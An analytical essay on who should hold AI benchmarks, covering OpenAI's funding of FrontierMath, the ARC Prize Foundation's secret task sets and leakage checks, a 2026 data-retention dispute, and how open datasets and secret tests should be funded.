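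The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who believed that OpenAI had reported o3's result accurately but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems. There are only 50 of these, so if a model can really solve 25% of such problems, chance alone could put its score anywhere from about 13% to 37%. Testing on these problems would reveal whether a model had memorised most of the answers but could easily miss a small unfair advantage. OpenAI also has the text of the 50 problems, so in principle it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

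According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the arrangement remained in place after the corrections of June 2026. It may work well for OpenAI's own research. But when the benchmark is used to compare OpenAI with Google, only OpenAI has the chance to study the kinds of question its models fail on, even if it never trains on the answers.

Epoch AI has since avoided the problem for part of mathematics. *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, and whose proposed solutions a computer can check. There is no answer key to leak, and a company that trained its model to solve one of these problems would have produced a new mathematical result. Few alignment questions allow this approach. For example, a program can check whether an agent deleted a file, but not whether it meant to deceive anyone.

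### ARC Prize: an independent custodian

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes tests of abstract reasoning, also takes money from AI companies, but on different terms. Under the policy in its *ARC Prize Verified*, sponsors can't see unpublished tasks or delay results, and the foundation names all its donors. Staff and board members with an interest in a laboratory take no part in decisions about its models. Three outside academics review the methods, but not every result.

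To test a company's model, the foundation usually has to send the tasks to the company's computers or those of another provider. It therefore keeps two secret sets of tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 "semi-private" tasks in the test's second version, which companies' systems have received and might have stored, and 120 fully private ones for the final scoring of a public competition. The foundation forbids providers from keeping the semi-private tasks, and it releases a new version of the test about once a year in case some leak anyway.

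Comparing scores on public and secret tasks can show that a system has overfitted to the public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that in 2024 the winner of an earlier competition scored 39% on the public tasks but 17% on the semi-private set. The public tasks were somewhat easier, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap. But difficulty alone can't explain it, because a newer system by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the semi-private set.

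The foundation also watches for the opposite pattern, a gap that narrows over the years, because it may mean that developers have obtained the secret tasks. That evidence is ambiguous, since a system that reasons well should also have no gap. Greenblatt's system had none when the semi-private set was new and had had little time to leak.

A data-retention rule made this kind of testing harder in 2026. In June Anthropic began keeping all prompts to its most capable models for at least 30 days to help defend against misuse and cyberattacks, even when customers reached the models through another company's cloud. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 under that rule. In September Anthropic introduced a system intended to give customers the same privacy as if it kept nothing, according to Constellation Research's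 *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Both sides had a reasonable safety concern, but for about three months the public had no independent score from the foundation for one of the leading models.

Independent custody has other drawbacks. The foundation scores a system on a single run costing at most $10,000, so luck affects the score. It generally tests commercial services only if they earn more than $10 million a month, because it expects a company with that much business to be under pressure to make its model work well beyond the benchmark. It also turns systems away because of cost, its small staff and the risk of exposing the secret tasks too often. Each member's use of a secret test slightly reduces its value to the others, so the test is not quite a club good in the textbook sense.

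The ARC Prize Foundation keeps some tasks secret but publishes its testing code and the models' answers to public tasks. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes data the foundation also released on how 458 people performed on the third version. Outsiders can therefore check much of the procedure, but not whether a secret task has a wrong answer.

### Which resources should be open

Training data and data-quality tools should usually be public goods, since each extra user may find a mistake. The exception is data that is dangerous in itself, such as working attack instructions. Providing this data on request can serve most legitimate researchers.

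Access to tests is harder to decide because people use them for different purposes. A researcher trying to reduce flattery needs to read the questions and see where the model failed, so an open test is more useful even if its scores gradually become less reliable. A regulator deciding whether a company may release a model needs a score from a test the company couldn't have prepared for.

For decisions like that, a club good with an independent custodian serves research better than an open file or a company-owned test. The custodian should publish a comparable sample of the questions, disclose who pays, and forbid every company it tests from seeing the rest. It should also pay a few outside specialists to check the secret items under a confidentiality agreement, because FrontierMath had many errors despite its expert authors and secret answer key.

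Funders should therefore pay for open datasets and secret tests differently. A grant like WMDP's can finish an open dataset, which other people can then copy, correct and add to their own collections even if its makers stop working on it. A secret test needs money every year because only its custodian can correct it, replace leaked items and run each new model on it.
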